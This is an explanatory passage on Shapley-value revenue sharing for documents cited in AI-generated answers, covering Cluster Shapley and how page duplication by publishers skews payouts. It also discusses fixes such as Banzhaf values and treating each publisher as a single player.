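If a query earns 2 cents and the company shares half, documents with Shapley values of 15, 15 and 10 get 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 cents. For subscription revenue, the formula uses each document's average value over all queries, so the utility needs a common scale. Log-likelihood would be a poor choice because long answers can have much larger total gains than short ones, and the documents behind them would get most of the money. A quality grade with a fixed maximum avoids this.

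Simple rules for dividing value among documents can give results far from the Shapley values. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested summaries of Amazon reviews for 24 products, with two queries per product and eight reviews per query. Splitting the value equally among the reviews gave an average error of more than 150%. Splitting it according to each review's relevance to the query gave an average error of more than 30%, and this rule also rewards every copy of a relevant text.

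#### Grouping similar texts

Computing exact Shapley values for eight reviews requires generating and grading 255 summaries. To reduce this number, Ye and Yoganarasimhan group reviews with similar embeddings, compute Shapley values for the groups, and divide each group's value equally among its members. If the eight reviews form four groups, 15 summaries are enough. Their method, Cluster Shapley, needed significantly fewer evaluations than Kernel SHAP or random orders to reach the same accuracy.

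Smaller groups take more computation, but the result is exact when every document is its own group. Larger groups may combine texts that are similar but not interchangeable. For example, a review that praises a controller's battery and one that complains about it may have similar embeddings, even though only one supports the summary.

#### The gain from duplicating a page

Suppose that two publishers each have one page stating the same fact, which is worth 30 to the answer. Their Shapley values are 15 each. If one publisher splits its page into two copies, three interchangeable pages share the 30 and get 10 each. The publisher that made the copy now receives 20, and its rival receives 10:

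| Copies from the first publisher | Value of each page | First publisher's total | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 |

MaxShapley gives the same amounts, because it divides equal support equally. Each page earns less when others repeat it, which is why Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that Shapley values discourage redundancy, but a publisher cares about the total for all its pages. The extra money comes entirely from the other publisher. Without a rival, the publisher would gain nothing from the copies, because it would already receive the full 30.

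The gain can be even larger if the retriever returns a fixed number of documents, because the second copy can take the rival's place in the prompt. The first publisher then receives all 30.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that search companies keep their retrieval and grading methods secret, which makes manipulation harder. But a publisher can duplicate a page without knowing much about these methods, because it only needs the system to retrieve both pages. Rewording the second page can get it past a filter for exact copies, though a comparison of embeddings may still catch it. Cluster Shapley would probably put all three pages in one group, but it would then divide the 30 equally among them, so the publisher would still get 20.

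Banzhaf values remove this incentive, because each of three interchangeable pages gets 7.5 and the publisher with two copies still gets 15. But Banzhaf values aren't budget balanced. Here they sum to 22.5, and rescaling them to sum to 30 gives that publisher 20 again.

A better solution is to treat each publisher as one player and remove all its pages together. The two publishers then get 15 each, no matter how many copies either makes. This requires the search company to know who owns each page. A publisher that puts its second copy on a site under another name can still collect 20.
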